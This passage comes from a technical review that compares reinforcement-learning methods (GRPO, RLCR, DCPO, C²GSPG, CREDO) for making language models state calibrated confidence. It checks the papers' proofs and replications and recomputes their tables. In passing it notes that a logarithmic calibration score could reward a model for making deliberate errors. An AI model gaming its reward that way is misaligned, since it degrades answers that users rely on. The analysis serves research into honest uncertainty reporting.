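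The problem is the absolute error. Suppose a model can estimate its success rate p on a question but cannot distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. In a large group, m equals p, so with λ = 0.5 the target is 0.5 + 0.5p for a right answer and 0.5p for a wrong one. The average absolute error is smallest at the target's median, so the best confidence is whichever of these two values occurs more often. The table compares that choice with an honest report of p (own calculations).

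| Success rate | Target if right | Target if wrong | Best confidence | Expected error at best confidence | Expected error of an honest report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.45 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| 0.6 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| 0.3 | 0.65 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.21 |
| 0.1 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.09 |

Under this reward, the best confidence is therefore 0.8 on a question the model gets right 60% of the time and 0.15 on one it gets right 30% of the time. A confidence between 0.25 and 0.75 is never the best unless the success rate is exactly 50%. In groups of eight, m varies by chance, which moves the best confidences for the two example questions slightly closer to their success rates, to 0.75 and 0.19 (own calculation).

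Plain absolute error against the outcome would favour stated confidences of 0 and 1, and mixing in the group's accuracy halves this distortion. Squared error would remove it, because squared error is minimised at the average of the two targets, weighted by how often each occurs, and that average is p.

Ma and colleagues prove that the best confidence, averaged over a question's answers, equals the model's accuracy on that question. But the proof assumes a strictly proper scoring rule, and absolute error isn't one, so it doesn't cover the reward they used. Matching average confidence to accuracy is also a weaker condition than calibration. For example, a model that is right half the time meets it even if it states a confidence of 0 whenever it is right and 1 whenever it is wrong.

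Even with squared error, the mixed target has a cost. Fan and colleagues, who use the same target in CREDO, prove that the best confidence for groups of eight is then

0.5625 × (chance that this answer is right) + 0.4375 × (success rate on the question)

For an answer that is 90% likely to be right, on a question with a success rate of 60%, this gives a target of 0.77 (own calculation). The target pulls the stated confidence towards the question's average success rate, so the confidence reflects less of the model's information about the particular answer. But the target's variance on a given question is only 34% of the variance of a single outcome.

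Ma and colleagues tried five values of λ on Qwen3-8B, averaging over five sets of mathematics problems:

| λ | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (own correctness only) | 58.7% | 0.138 |
| 0.25 | 59.4% | 0.130 |
| 0.5 | 60.8% | 0.128 |
| 0.75 | 61.1% | 0.167 |
| 1 (group accuracy only) | 60.5% | 0.209 |

The last row is surprising, because with λ = 1 the best confidence for a model that can judge difficulty exactly is the true success rate. Real models can only estimate difficulty, so under absolute error their best confidence is the median group accuracy of the questions that look equally hard. If five such questions have group accuracies of 1, 1, 1, 0.5 and 0, the best single confidence is 1, although the average accuracy is 0.7 (own calculation). With λ = 1, the model also gets no reward for noticing a mistake in its own solution. On the hard problems of AIME25, this version had an ECE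 of 0.433, compared with 0.130 for the mixture.

### Does GRPO raise stated confidence?

To show why reasoning models need such a method, Ma and colleagues tracked Qwen3-8B's confidence during GRPO training. They measured it on AIME24, a set of 30 problems from a demanding American school mathematics competition. Mean confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and its variance fell from 0.006 to about 0.001.

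This rise in mean confidence was probably in the probabilities the model assigns to the tokens of its response, not in the confidence it states as a number. Ma and colleagues measure both. Alongside the rise, they report that overconfidence grew from 0.312 to 0.362, and these two values match their averages for token probabilities over all five sets. For stated confidence, overconfidence fell from 0.426 to 0.363. Ni, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Experience, Separate Learning*, measured the stated confidence of the same model on similar problems and found almost no change, from 0.983 before GRPO training to 0.974 after it.

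The size of the rise is also hard to reconcile with the paper's other results. With a mean confidence of 0.98 and an accuracy of 42.5% on AIME24, the ECE would have to be at least the difference between the two, 0.55 (own calculation), but the main results list an ECE of 0.37 for token probabilities.

Ma and colleagues measure overconfidence with positive calibration error (PCE), which they define as the part of ECE that comes from bins in which confidence exceeds accuracy. By this definition, PCE can't be larger than ECE, but several of the printed values are. GRPO's token probabilities on AIME24 have a PCE of 0.505 and an ECE of 0.370, and DCPO's stated confidence has a PCE of 0.212 and an ECE of 0.188. The code may weight the bins differently from the formula. ECE is safer than PCE for comparing methods.

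GRPO plausibly concentrates token probabilities, since it makes successful responses more probable. Ma and colleagues go further and claim that the best possible model under a correctness reward always gives a single right response with probability 1. But by their own proof, any mixture of right responses earns the same maximum reward, so the reward permits this concentration without requiring it. The argument is also about token probabilities, not the confidence number a model writes.

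### The claimed conflict between accuracy and calibration

Ma and colleagues' main argument for separate advantages is that improving accuracy and improving calibration pull the model's parameters in opposite directions. For a given question, let J be the model's accuracy and C its average confidence over its possible responses. The calibration loss ℓ(C, J) measures the gap between them, for example as (C − J)².

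The argument rests on three assumptions. The model is overconfident, so C exceeds J. Confidence and correctness are positively correlated. And when C exceeds J, raising C makes the loss worse. Ma and colleagues then compute an inner product of two gradients, one for raising accuracy and one for lowering the calibration loss. It is positive if the gradients point in broadly the same direction and negative if they oppose each other. They obtain

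−(∂ℓ/∂C) × Cov(correctness, confidence)

which is negative under the assumptions.

The full proof, in the paper's appendix, leaves out a term. The loss depends on both C and J, and training changes both, but the proof differentiates only with respect to C, in effect holding accuracy fixed as the target. Right answers tend to come with higher confidence, so making them more frequent raises average confidence, which counts as harm in the proof. The missing term would reflect that higher accuracy also brings the target closer to the confidence.

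With squared error and the missing term restored, the inner product is

2(C − J) × J(1 − J) × (1 − D)

where D is the average confidence on right answers minus the average on wrong ones (own derivation, using the same inner product). D can't exceed 1, and it equals 1 only if every right answer comes with a confidence of 1 and every wrong one with 0, in which case the model isn't overconfident. For an overconfident model that is sometimes right and sometimes wrong, the product is therefore positive, and the gradients agree.

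Suppose a model is right 40% of the time and states an average confidence of 0.95 when it is right and 0.85 when it is wrong. Its overall average confidence is 0.89, which is 0.49 above its accuracy. If accuracy rises to 50% and the model stays as confident as before in both its right and wrong answers, overall average confidence rises to 0.90 and the gap shrinks to 0.40 (own calculation). The model is better calibrated only because more of its answers are right.

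RLCR also doesn't train on this loss. It scores each answer against its own outcome. At the high confidence levels that overconfident models state, its Brier term is higher for correct answers than for incorrect ones, as is the correctness reward.

### C²GSPG: a combined objective whose parts agree

A method that Ma and colleagues use as a baseline, under the name CCGSPG, comes with a proof of the opposite claim. Liu, Wang and Xu (2025), in *C²GSPG*, take the geometric mean of a response's token probabilities as its confidence c. To the usual training objective they add a term with weight β,

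β × [ r log c + (1 − r) log(1 − c) ]

where r is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The correctness part changes a response's probability in the direction of r − m, with m the group's average reward, and the added term in the direction of r − c. Both are positive for right answers and negative for wrong ones, whatever the values of m and c, so the two parts never conflict.

The agreement follows from defining confidence as the probability of the text, because lowering confidence in a wrong answer is then the same as making that answer less likely. The proof doesn't apply when confidence is a number that the model writes, or when answers can receive partial credit. For example, an answer with a reward of 0.5 in a group that averages 0.3 should become more likely, but if its confidence is 0.8, the calibration term would make it less likely. Liu, Wang and Xu switch that term off in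 such cases.

Their experiments still show a trade-off. With Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, raising β from 0.01 to 0.5 lowered ECE from 0.491 to 0.464, but accuracy also fell, from 44.6% to 43.4%. They explain that when the two signals agree, they act like a higher learning rate, and a step that is too large does damage even in the right direction. A loss of accuracy under a combined objective therefore isn't evidence that the gradients oppose each other.

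An ECE of 0.46 is still very poor, possibly because of how confidence is defined. To express 45% confidence, the model would have to give the tokens it writes an average probability of 0.45, and it could hardly write coherent mathematics that way (own reasoning). On short logic puzzles, where accuracy reached 79%, ECE fell to 0.126. *Calibration-Aware Policy Optimization for Reasoning LLMs* (2026) also reports stable joint training of accuracy and calibration, using advantages that account for the model's uncertainty.

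### How a shared advantage can still do harm

A combined reward can interfere with learning even if the gradients agree on average. On hard questions, a well-calibrated model states low confidence, which makes the difference between RLCR's rewards for right and wrong answers small. At a confidence of 0.1, a right answer earns 0.19 and a wrong one −0.01, a difference of 0.20. A wrong answer at a confidence of 0.4 earns −0.16, which is 0.15 less than at 0.1 (own calculation). The stated confidence then affects how strongly training discourages a solution almost as much as the solution's correctness does.

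DCPO gives both wrong solutions the same advantage, and it gives a rare right solution its full advantage regardless of the confidence stated after it. If this is why separation helps, it should help most on hard problems.

### Results on mathematics and code

Ma and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, with its long "thinking" mode switched off, for about 120 steps on the DeepScaleR collection of mathematics problems. They tested it on MATH-500, two years of the AIME competition and two years of the easier AMC. For code, they trained the model on programming problems and tested it on two editions of LiveCodeBench and on HumanEval+. They repeated the mathematics experiment with two other models. The table gives averages over the test sets, most of them calculated for this report.

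| Model and task | Measure | GRPO | RLCR | DCPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, mathematics | Accuracy | 60.4% | 56.5% | 60.8% |
| | ECE | 0.248 | 0.139 | 0.128 |
| Qwen3-8B, code | Accuracy | 51.4% | 48.2% | 51.5% |
| | ECE | 0.287 | 0.186 | 0.175 |
| Qwen3-14B, mathematics | Accuracy | 64.3% | 59.8% | 64.5% |
| | ECE | 0.217 | 0.140 | 0.135 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, mathematics | Accuracy | 14.1% | 10.6% | 14.1% |
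| | ECE | 0.550 | 0.334 | 0.315 |

GRPO's confidence in the first row comes from token probabilities, because the model wasn't prompted to state its confidence. When it was, GRPO's ECE was 0.372.

DCPO matched GRPO's accuracy in all four experiments, while RLCR lost 3 to 5 points. DCPO was only slightly better calibrated than RLCR, with an ECE 0.005 to 0.019 lower. So in these experiments, separation improved on RLCR more in accuracy than in stated confidence. Discrimination on AIME25 is a partial exception, with an AUROC of 0.95 for DCPO and 0.62 for RLCR, though these figures are imprecise with only 30 problems.

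C²GSPG reached 57.6% accuracy on the mathematics sets, with an ECE of 0.230. Its confidence comes from token probabilities, so the fair comparison is with GRPO's accuracy of 60.4% and ECE of 0.248. C²GSPG was only slightly better calibrated than GRPO, and its accuracy was almost 3 points lower.

Ma and colleagues also removed the separation from DCPO and kept the rest. Accuracy on mathematics fell from 60.8% to 57.3%, and ECE rose from 0.128 to 0.258. They take this as evidence of strong interference between the gradients. The fall in accuracy fits RLCR's result, but the rise in ECE can't come from the shared advantage alone, because RLCR also uses a shared advantage and had an ECE of 0.139. The absolute error is a more likely cause. SaySelf's simpler reward also added a correctness reward to an absolute error, and it made the stated confidence useless.

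Another of their doubtful conclusions is that GRPO distorts the model's internal representations so much that later calibration can't work. They base this on a classifier, trained after GRPO to predict whether answers were right, that had an AUROC of only 0.575. But the classifier received only token probabilities, not the internal representations. Ni and colleagues trained a small network on the internal representations of a GRPO-trained Qwen3-8B and reached an AUROC of about 0.87.

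### Does a summed reward cost accuracy?

Ma and colleagues illustrate RLCR's loss of accuracy with AIME24, where it scored 32.8% and GRPO scored 40.0%, a difference of about two of the 30 problems. RLCR also scored lower on AIME25 (24.1% against 28.3%), but higher on MATH-500 (90.2% against 88.0%), AMC23 (75.0% against 72.0%) and AMC24 (60.5% against 58.9%). Averaged over the five sets, RLCR scored 56.5% and GRPO 57.4%. If every problem counts equally instead of every set, RLCR is ahead by about 1.5 points (own calculation).

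In this comparison, both models state a confidence. GRPO is more accurate, at 60.4%, when it isn't prompted for one, perhaps because its training didn't include that format. A developer deciding whether to add a confidence reward would compare RLCR with this higher figure, which RLCR trails by 3.9 points. GRPO also loses most of those points when it states a confidence. DCPO is the only one of the three methods that states a confidence without losing accuracy.

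Two later papers repeated the comparison on Qwen3-8B with their own code. Fan and colleagues averaged the results of three training runs over seven mathematics sets, and Ni and colleagues used the same five sets as Ma and colleagues.

| Experiment | Measure | GRPO, no confidence | GRPO, stated confidence | RLCR | DCPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues | Accuracy | 60.4% | 57.4% | 56.5% | 60.8% |
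| | ECE | | 0.372 | 0.139 | 0.128 |
| Fan and colleagues | Accuracy | | 70.6% | 68.2% | 72.2% |
| | ECE | | 0.199 | 0.159 | 0.217 |
| Ni and colleagues | Accuracy | 63.8% | 60.2% | 53.9% | 58.8% |
| | ECE | | 0.339 | 0.105 | 0.139 |

RLCR was 4 to 5 points less accurate than DCPO in all three experiments. The experiment by Fan and colleagues is the cleanest test because all the methods that state a confidence used the same prompt, including the request for an analysis of the uncertainty. The 4-point gap in that experiment is about three times its standard error (own calculation).

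The loss occurs mainly where the small differences in RLCR's reward should matter most. On MATH-500, RLCR, DCPO and GRPO without stated confidence scored within a point of one another in the experiments by both Ma and Ni. On AIME24, Ni and colleagues measured 32.3% for RLCR, 39.3% for DCPO and 43.0% for GRPO with stated confidence, so the drop that Ma and colleagues found there was not just chance.

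Even so, RLCR doesn't always reduce accuracy. Damani and colleagues found almost no loss in mathematics with Qwen2.5-7B. In single runs with smaller Qwen3 models, Fan and colleagues measured accuracies of 49.4% for RLCR and 46.0% for GRPO at 1.7 billion parameters, and 66.3% for RLCR and 66.0% for GRPO at 4 billion. Part of the loss in the larger models may come from how others implemented RLCR. Damani and colleagues left out the division by the standard deviation, while Ni and colleagues describe using the standard normalisation, which includes it. In Ni and colleagues' experiment, over 99% of RLCR's confidences on AMC24 were in the lowest or highest tenth of the scale, and the division can produce such extreme confidences.

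Both replications contradict the claim that DCPO calibrates best. RLCR had the lower ECE in each, and the gap was wider in code, where Fan and colleagues measured 0.075 for RLCR and 0.153 for DCPO. RLCR also stayed better calibrated on new kinds of task. Fan and colleagues tested mathematics-trained models on code and measured an ECE of 0.228 for RLCR, 0.330 for DCPO and 0.315 for GRPO. On factual questions, Ni and colleagues measured 0.354 for RLCR and 0.483 for DCPO. One would expect these results if DCPO's absolute error trains calibration less well than RLCR's Brier score, but nobody has tested DCPO with a squared error and everything else unchanged.

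The papers also disagree about how finely DCPO's confidence varies. Ma and colleagues describe its distribution as balanced and continuous. In Fan and colleagues' experiment, DCPO's confidence allowed only 22 different thresholds in mathematics and 10 in code, and half of the code answers had the highest confidence value.

### What the mask can't separate

The mask keeps the confidence advantage away from the answer's tokens, but both advantages still update the parameters of one network. When λ was varied, accuracy ranged from 58.7% to 61.1%, even though λ appears only in the confidence reward and can't change the advantage of any answer token. Either training the confidence also changed the answers, or single training runs differ by about 2 points through chance. In both cases, the 3.5-point gain that Ma and colleagues got from separating the advantages is less certain than it looks.

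Ni and colleagues found that DCPO's accuracy fell from 62.2% at step 80 to 58.8% at step 120, while its ECE improved from 0.220 to 0.139. They suggest that the two goals interfere through the shared parameters. DCPO finished 5 points below the GRPO model that was not required to state a confidence, so the match with GRPO that Ma and colleagues reported did not hold in this experiment.

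## Training confidence by a direct loss instead of a reward

DCPO gives the confidence tokens their own advantage, but the model still writes its confidence as a number, and training can only reward or penalise the numbers it happens to write. CREDO, the method of Fan and colleagues, removes the written number. It trains the answer with reinforcement learning and the confidence with an ordinary differentiable loss.

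### Two costs of a written number

Fan and colleagues trace two problems to having the model write its confidence as a number. The first is that a language model samples its text, so it can write different numbers in the same situation. Suppose an answer is 70% likely to be right and the model writes 0.6 half the time and 0.8 the other half. The average is correct, but the expected Brier score is 0.01 worse than if the model always wrote 0.7 (own calculation). This difference is the variance of the written number, and it persists until the model always writes the same number in that situation.

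This penalty is small, and always writing the same number in one situation does no harm. But models also write the same few numbers in very different situations, which is a problem in practice because right and wrong answers then share a value and no threshold can separate them. The models trained with GRPO, RLCR and DCPO each used the equivalent of fewer than ten equally common values.

Fan and colleagues claim that redesigning the reward cannot remove these problems. Their proof covers the variance but not the clustering on a few values, which CARE's diversity rewards target. The prompt Fan and colleagues used may also have contributed to the clustering, because its example confidences, 0.3 and 0.8, suggest using one decimal place.

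Using a reward also gives a weak learning signal. If the model writes 0.9 next to a wrong answer, the Brier reward is −0.81. That value alone isn't enough to determine whether 0.8 would have been better, so training has to sample responses with other numbers. A differentiable loss gives the direction immediately. The derivative of (c − 0)² at c = 0.9 is 1.8, so lowering c reduces the loss.

To avoid both costs, the confidence has to meet three requirements:

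- It is computed from the model's output probabilities, not sampled from them.
- It can take any value between 0 and 1, not just the numbers the model tends to write.
- The loss is differentiable in it, and the same pass through the network that generates the response also yields its exact value.

The average of all the numbers the model might write is not random, but computing it requires going through every possible number, so it fails the last requirement.

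### How CREDO computes and trains the confidence

A CREDO response contains a solution with its answer, an analysis of what might be wrong, and a slot for the confidence. Fan and colleagues add two reserved tokens to the vocabulary, one for high and one for low confidence. At the slot, the confidence is

c = P(high) / ( P(high) + P(low) ) = σ( z_high − z_low )

where z_high and z_low are the network's raw scores for the two tokens. A difference of 2 gives a confidence of 0.88 (own calculation). The calibration loss is the average of (c_i − t_i)² over the responses, where the target t_i mixes the answer's own correctness with the group's accuracy, as in DCPO. The full loss is

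L = −J + α × L_cal

where J is the GRPO objective, L_cal the calibration loss and α = 0.03.

The squared error does very little to correct the most confident errors. For a target of 0, it changes the score difference z_high − z_low at a rate of 2c²(1 − c), which is 0.16 at a confidence of 0.9 but only 0.02 at 0.99. A logarithmic loss would have a rate of c, which keeps growing with confidence (own derivation). The logarithmic score was dangerous in RLCR because it could reward deliberate errors, but that danger disappears when the score doesn't train the answer.

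The calibration loss treats the finished text as fixed, so it doesn't directly raise or lower the probability of any reasoning token based on the confidence that followed. It still affects the reasoning indirectly, because the scores at the confidence slot depend on the network's internal states at every earlier token. The gradient therefore also changes parameters that produce the reasoning.

CREDO also keeps two connections that run through rewards. The text of the analysis has its own advantage, based on a reward of 1 − (t − c)², so confidence training is not entirely free of rewards. And the confidence changes how strongly each answer trains the model. The discrepancy s_i = |a_i − c_i| measures how surprising the outcome was, and the answer's advantage is multiplied by

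w_i = 1 + κ × (s_i − mean of s over the group)

The table shows this for four invented answers with κ = 0.5, the value for code (own calculation).

| Answer | Confidence | Discrepancy | Advantage before weighting | Advantage after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 0.9 | 0.1 | +1 | +0.83 |
| Right | 0.3 | 0.7 | +1 | +1.13 |
| Wrong | 0.8 | 0.8 | −1 | −1.18 |
| Wrong | 0.2 | 0.2 | −1 | −0.88 |

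Like RLCR, this method penalises a confident error more than a hesitant one. For right answers, it rewards an unexpected success more than an expected one, whereas RLCR does the reverse. The weight is always positive, so it can't turn a wrong answer's penalty into a reward.

### Accuracy and calibration against reward-based methods

Fan and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics or code and tested each model on both. The table gives averages over three training runs.

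| Training and test | Method | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, tested on mathematics | GRPO | 70.6% | 0.199 | 0.78 |
| | RLCR | 68.2% | 0.159 | 0.83 |
| | DCPO | 72.2% | 0.217 | 0.85 |
| | CREDO | 75.2% | 0.103 | 0.93 |
| Code, tested on code | GRPO | 58.1% | 0.182 | 0.75 |
| | RLCR | 55.3% | 0.075 | 0.82 |
| | DCPO | 57.6% | 0.153 | 0.78 |
| | CREDO | 60.0% | 0.064 | 0.85 |
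| Code, tested on mathematics | GRPO | 56.4% | 0.335 | 0.73 |
| | RLCR | 51.5% | 0.170 | 0.82 |
| | DCPO | 54.8% | 0.205 | 0.76 |
| | CREDO | 56.0% | 0.117 | 0.86 |

CREDO's lead is clearest in mathematics, especially on hard problems. On AIME 2025 its ECE was 0.129, compared with 0.345 for RLCR and 0.388 for DCPO. On MATH-500, where every trained model was right at least 93% of the time, GRPO had the lowest ECE, because constant high confidence is well calibrated when nearly all answers are correct. In code, CREDO's leads over GRPO in accuracy and over RLCR in ECE are both small enough to be due to chance.

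The readout also gives users finer control. In mathematics it allowed 372 different thresholds, compared with 22 for DCPO. Among the most confident half of the answers, 98.6% were right with CREDO and 95.8% with DCPO.

Part of the gain in ranking needs no new training. For the models that write a number, Fan and colleagues replaced the written digit with an average of all the possible digits, weighted by their probabilities. GRPO's AUROC in mathematics rose from 0.78 to 0.86, slightly above what RLCR and DCPO reached with the same averaging, although the GRPO model was trained only for correctness. In code, DCPO's AUROC rose to 0.85, level with CREDO. ECE hardly changed in most cases. So the GRPO model already had useful information about its errors, but its written numbers left most of it out.

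### Which part of the design helps

Several variants, each trained once, separate the parts of the method:

| Variant | Accuracy, mathematics | ECE, mathematics | AUROC, mathematics | Accuracy, code | ECE, code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CREDO | 75.3% | 0.094 | 0.93 | 61.4% | 0.052 |
| CREDO without discrepancy weighting | 72.1% | 0.122 | 0.90 | 57.2% | 0.051 |
| GRPO with a separate confidence layer | 70.2% | 0.106 | 0.90 | 59.9% | 0.125 |
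| Same readout, trained by reward | 69.5% | 0.262 | 0.87 | 58.8% | 0.187 |
| Written digits, trained by direct loss | 67.6% | 0.251 | 0.67 | 58.7% | 0.180 |

The method in the third row separates answer training from confidence training most fully. It trains the answers on correctness alone and uses a logarithmic loss to train a small added output layer to predict whether each answer is right. This layer does the same job as the separate classifier in the RLCR experiments, but doesn't require a second large model. The method was almost as well calibrated as CREDO in mathematics and much better calibrated than RLCR or DCPO, but RLCR had a lower ECE in code.

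In mathematics, CREDO's advantage over this simple design is therefore mostly higher accuracy. Part of that advantage seems to come from discrepancy weighting, which makes the separation less complete by letting confidence influence answer training. Removing the reward for the analysis lowered mathematics accuracy even more, to 69.6%.

The size of the accuracy gain is uncertain. Changing α from 0.03 to 0.01, 0.05 or 0.10 lowered accuracy in mathematics to about 71%, with no trend across the three values, while ECE stayed between 0.089 and 0.123. Nothing in the method explains why 0.03 should work best. If Fan and colleagues chose their settings on these test sets, the accuracy lead is somewhat overstated. The same doubt applies to their suggestion that analysing uncertainty improves the answers. Accuracy fell to 70.9% without the analysis, but the model writes the analysis after the answer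 and isn't allowed to revise anything, so any benefit would have to come through the shared parameters.

The last two rows are weaker evidence than they seem. The fourth row is meant to show that a reward can't train the readout well. But if the reward is the one CREDO uses in its analysis, it depends on c and not on which of the two tokens the model writes, so it doesn't favor either token (own derivation). The row's ECE of 0.262 is close to the 0.241 of a run without the calibration loss. In the last row, the digits trained with the direct loss were less informative than GRPO's digits, which had no such training. That looks more like a failed training run than a limit of written digits.

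### What the reader loses

CREDO's prompt tells the model to end with the high token if its answer is more likely right than wrong, and with the low token otherwise. The model's text contains no number, so a reader who sees only the text can't tell an answer at 0.55 confidence from one at 0.99. With ordinary sampling, the token can also mislead, because at a confidence of 0.6 the model writes "low" about 40% of the time (own calculation).

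Software needs access to the token probabilities to use the actual confidence. This is a small limitation for a developer who runs the model, because an interface can compute and display the number, but a larger one for someone who receives only text through another company's service. The number also isn't in the conversation unless software inserts it, so the model may be unable to refer to it later, for example when a user asks how sure it was (own reasoning).

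A hidden number can also conflict with the wording of the answer. In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) describe a "visibility problem" in which a model's internal states may indicate that its reasoning is fragile while its text is fluent and confident. They therefore train the model to express doubt in its response.

### What a reward for written confidence changes inside the model

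Guo and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model using GRPO, with a reward of 2q − q² for a right answer and −q² for a wrong one. This reward is algebraically identical to RLCR's (own derivation). Across factual questions, accuracy rose from 34.5% to 35.8% and ECE fell from 0.383 to 0.049.

The share of wrong answers that had a confidence above 0.7 fell from 88.6% to 3.9%. Many errors moved to the middle of the scale, and 31% of all wrong answers had a confidence between 0.5 and 0.7 after training. The paper's tables give different figures for the total share above 0.5. One is 34.9%, which fits the counts for each confidence band. The other is 3.5%, which may be the share above a higher threshold.

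A model can make fewer confident errors just by stating high confidence less often, so a drop in these errors doesn't by itself show that it can recognise its mistakes. Average confidence fell from 0.87 to 0.40 after training. On TriviaQA, the trained model was right 68% of the time, but its average confidence was about 0.48 (own calculation). However, the model also got better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. In a test with repeated samples of each question, answers to questions with a confidence of at least 0.7 were right 24% of the time before training and 78% after.

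Guo and colleagues compared the two models' next-token probabilities at each position. The probabilities differed mainly at the confidence digit and changed little at individual reasoning tokens. The researchers also measured how similar the internal representations at the confidence position were before and after training, on a scale where 1 means the same geometry. Similarity stayed close to 1 in every layer, but the link between these representations and the stated number changed. Before training, the last layers favoured high digits for both right and wrong answers. Afterwards, they favoured low digits for many of the wrong answers.

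In another test, they replaced the model's internal state at a single position. Replacing it at the confidence digit had almost no effect, while replacing it at random positions in the reasoning had more. They take this as suggestive evidence that the model gathers the information over the course of its reasoning and only expresses it at the end. This fits the result for GRPO's digit probabilities, which also ranked answers well, even before any training for confidence.

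A direct loss can do worse than a reward. Guo and colleagues also fine-tuned the model to reproduce target confidences as text. This gave an ECE of 0.226 and lowered exact-match accuracy from 24.5% to 21.1%, while the reward gave an ECE of 0.036 and an accuracy of 27.4%. The usual loss for text treats each digit as a separate category, so if the target is 0.9, writing 0.1 is no worse than writing 0.8. CREDO's squared error increases with distance from the target (own reasoning).

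### When confidence follows consistency instead of accuracy

If training mostly brings out information already in the network, its value depends on what that information is. *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition* (Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer, 2026) studied this in ten open models, including versions of Qwen, Llama and Mistral. The models predicted their accuracy on multiple-choice questions, then answered them without written reasoning.

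The questions covered science, medicine and arithmetic, with four or ten options, which made five datasets in all. For each question, accuracy is the probability the model gives to the right option. Consistency measures how concentrated its probabilities are, whichever option they favour:

consistency = 1 − H / log M

where H is the entropy of the model's probabilities and M the number of options. It is 0 if all options are equally likely and 1 if one option has all the probability.

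Yax and colleagues added a small set of trainable parameters and an output that gives a number between 0 and 1, and trained both with a squared-error loss to predict accuracy. This keeps confidence training completely separate from training for answer quality. The model can no longer answer questions when the added parameters are switched on, so the answers come from the original model. For the tests, the researchers kept whole topics out of training.

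Before training, the models' written confidence had a correlation of only 0.04 with accuracy. After training, the correlation between the trained output and accuracy was 0.73 on the held-out topics. Some of this gain may come from switching from written numbers to a trained output. It is more revealing to compare confidence's correlation with accuracy to its correlation with consistency. The table gives the first minus the second, so a negative value means that confidence followed consistency more closely.

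| Trained on | Tested on | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Science or medicine | Held-out topics of the same dataset | −0.12 |
| Science or medicine | All five datasets | −0.13 |
| Arithmetic | Held-out arithmetic of the same dataset | +0.27 |
| Arithmetic | Science or medicine | −0.14 |

The held-out arithmetic questions were multiplications by a single digit, very similar to the training questions. The held-out topics in science and medicine, such as philosophy and ophthalmology, were quite different from the other topics. Arithmetic itself doesn't explain the third row, since models trained on the other subjects followed consistency on arithmetic too.

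A model that bases its confidence on consistency stays confident when it is consistently wrong. Suppose a question has four options and the model gives 97% to one of them and 1% to each of the others. Consistency is 0.88 either way, but accuracy is 0.97 if the favoured option is right and 0.01 if it is wrong. If nothing inside the network distinguishes the two cases, the squared error is lowest when the model predicts the average accuracy over all such questions. If the favoured option is right 80% of the time, that average is 0.78, so the model is well calibrated on average but also predicts 0.78 when the favoured option is wrong. On an unfamiliar topic where the favoured option is right only half the time, the average accuracy is 0.49, and the same prediction is 0.29 too high (own calculations).

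On held-out medical topics, the confidence of one model, Qwen3.5-9B, had a correlation of 0.94 with consistency and 0.81 with accuracy. The model never predicted an accuracy below 25%, the level of chance, even though it was nearly always wrong on many questions. Yax and colleagues point out that a model can learn a false claim from its training text as firmly as a true one, and that both may then produce the same internal signal.

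On questions close to the training data, a model can set its confidence more accurately by learning which kinds of question it tends to get wrong, and the models learned this later in training. On science and medicine, their confidence at first followed consistency. It later matched accuracy almost perfectly on the training questions, but it still followed consistency on the held-out topics. Longer training therefore mostly taught the models how well they did on particular questions.

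One objection is that an output at the last layer could simply copy how concentrated the model's answer probabilities are, because that layer contains them almost directly. Yax and colleagues repeated the training with the output halfway through the network. The correlation with accuracy fell from 0.73 to 0.55, but on science and medicine confidence still followed consistency more closely than accuracy, by 0.13. On arithmetic, accuracy's advantage over consistency almost disappeared, and so did the overall relationship between distance from the training data and which of the two confidence followed. The evidence that closeness to the training data matters therefore depends heavily on the arithmetic questions.

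The correlations also don't prove that the network measures its own consistency. Any predictor that can't detect errors the network makes consistently will tend to track consistency more closely than accuracy, whatever it uses internally (own reasoning).

These models predicted their accuracy without seeing a solution, whereas CREDO and RLCR judge a finished solution, where a mistake may be visible. But their confidence also gets worse on data unlike their training data. CREDO's ECE on code was 0.064 after training on code and 0.138 after training on mathematics. Rewarding Doubt's AUROC also fell on new kinds of questions.

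Firm errors are a particular problem for systems that use confidence to decide when to check an answer. A system that looks up documents only when confidence is low would miss these errors, and sampling several answers wouldn't reveal them either, because the model would keep giving the same wrong one (own reasoning).
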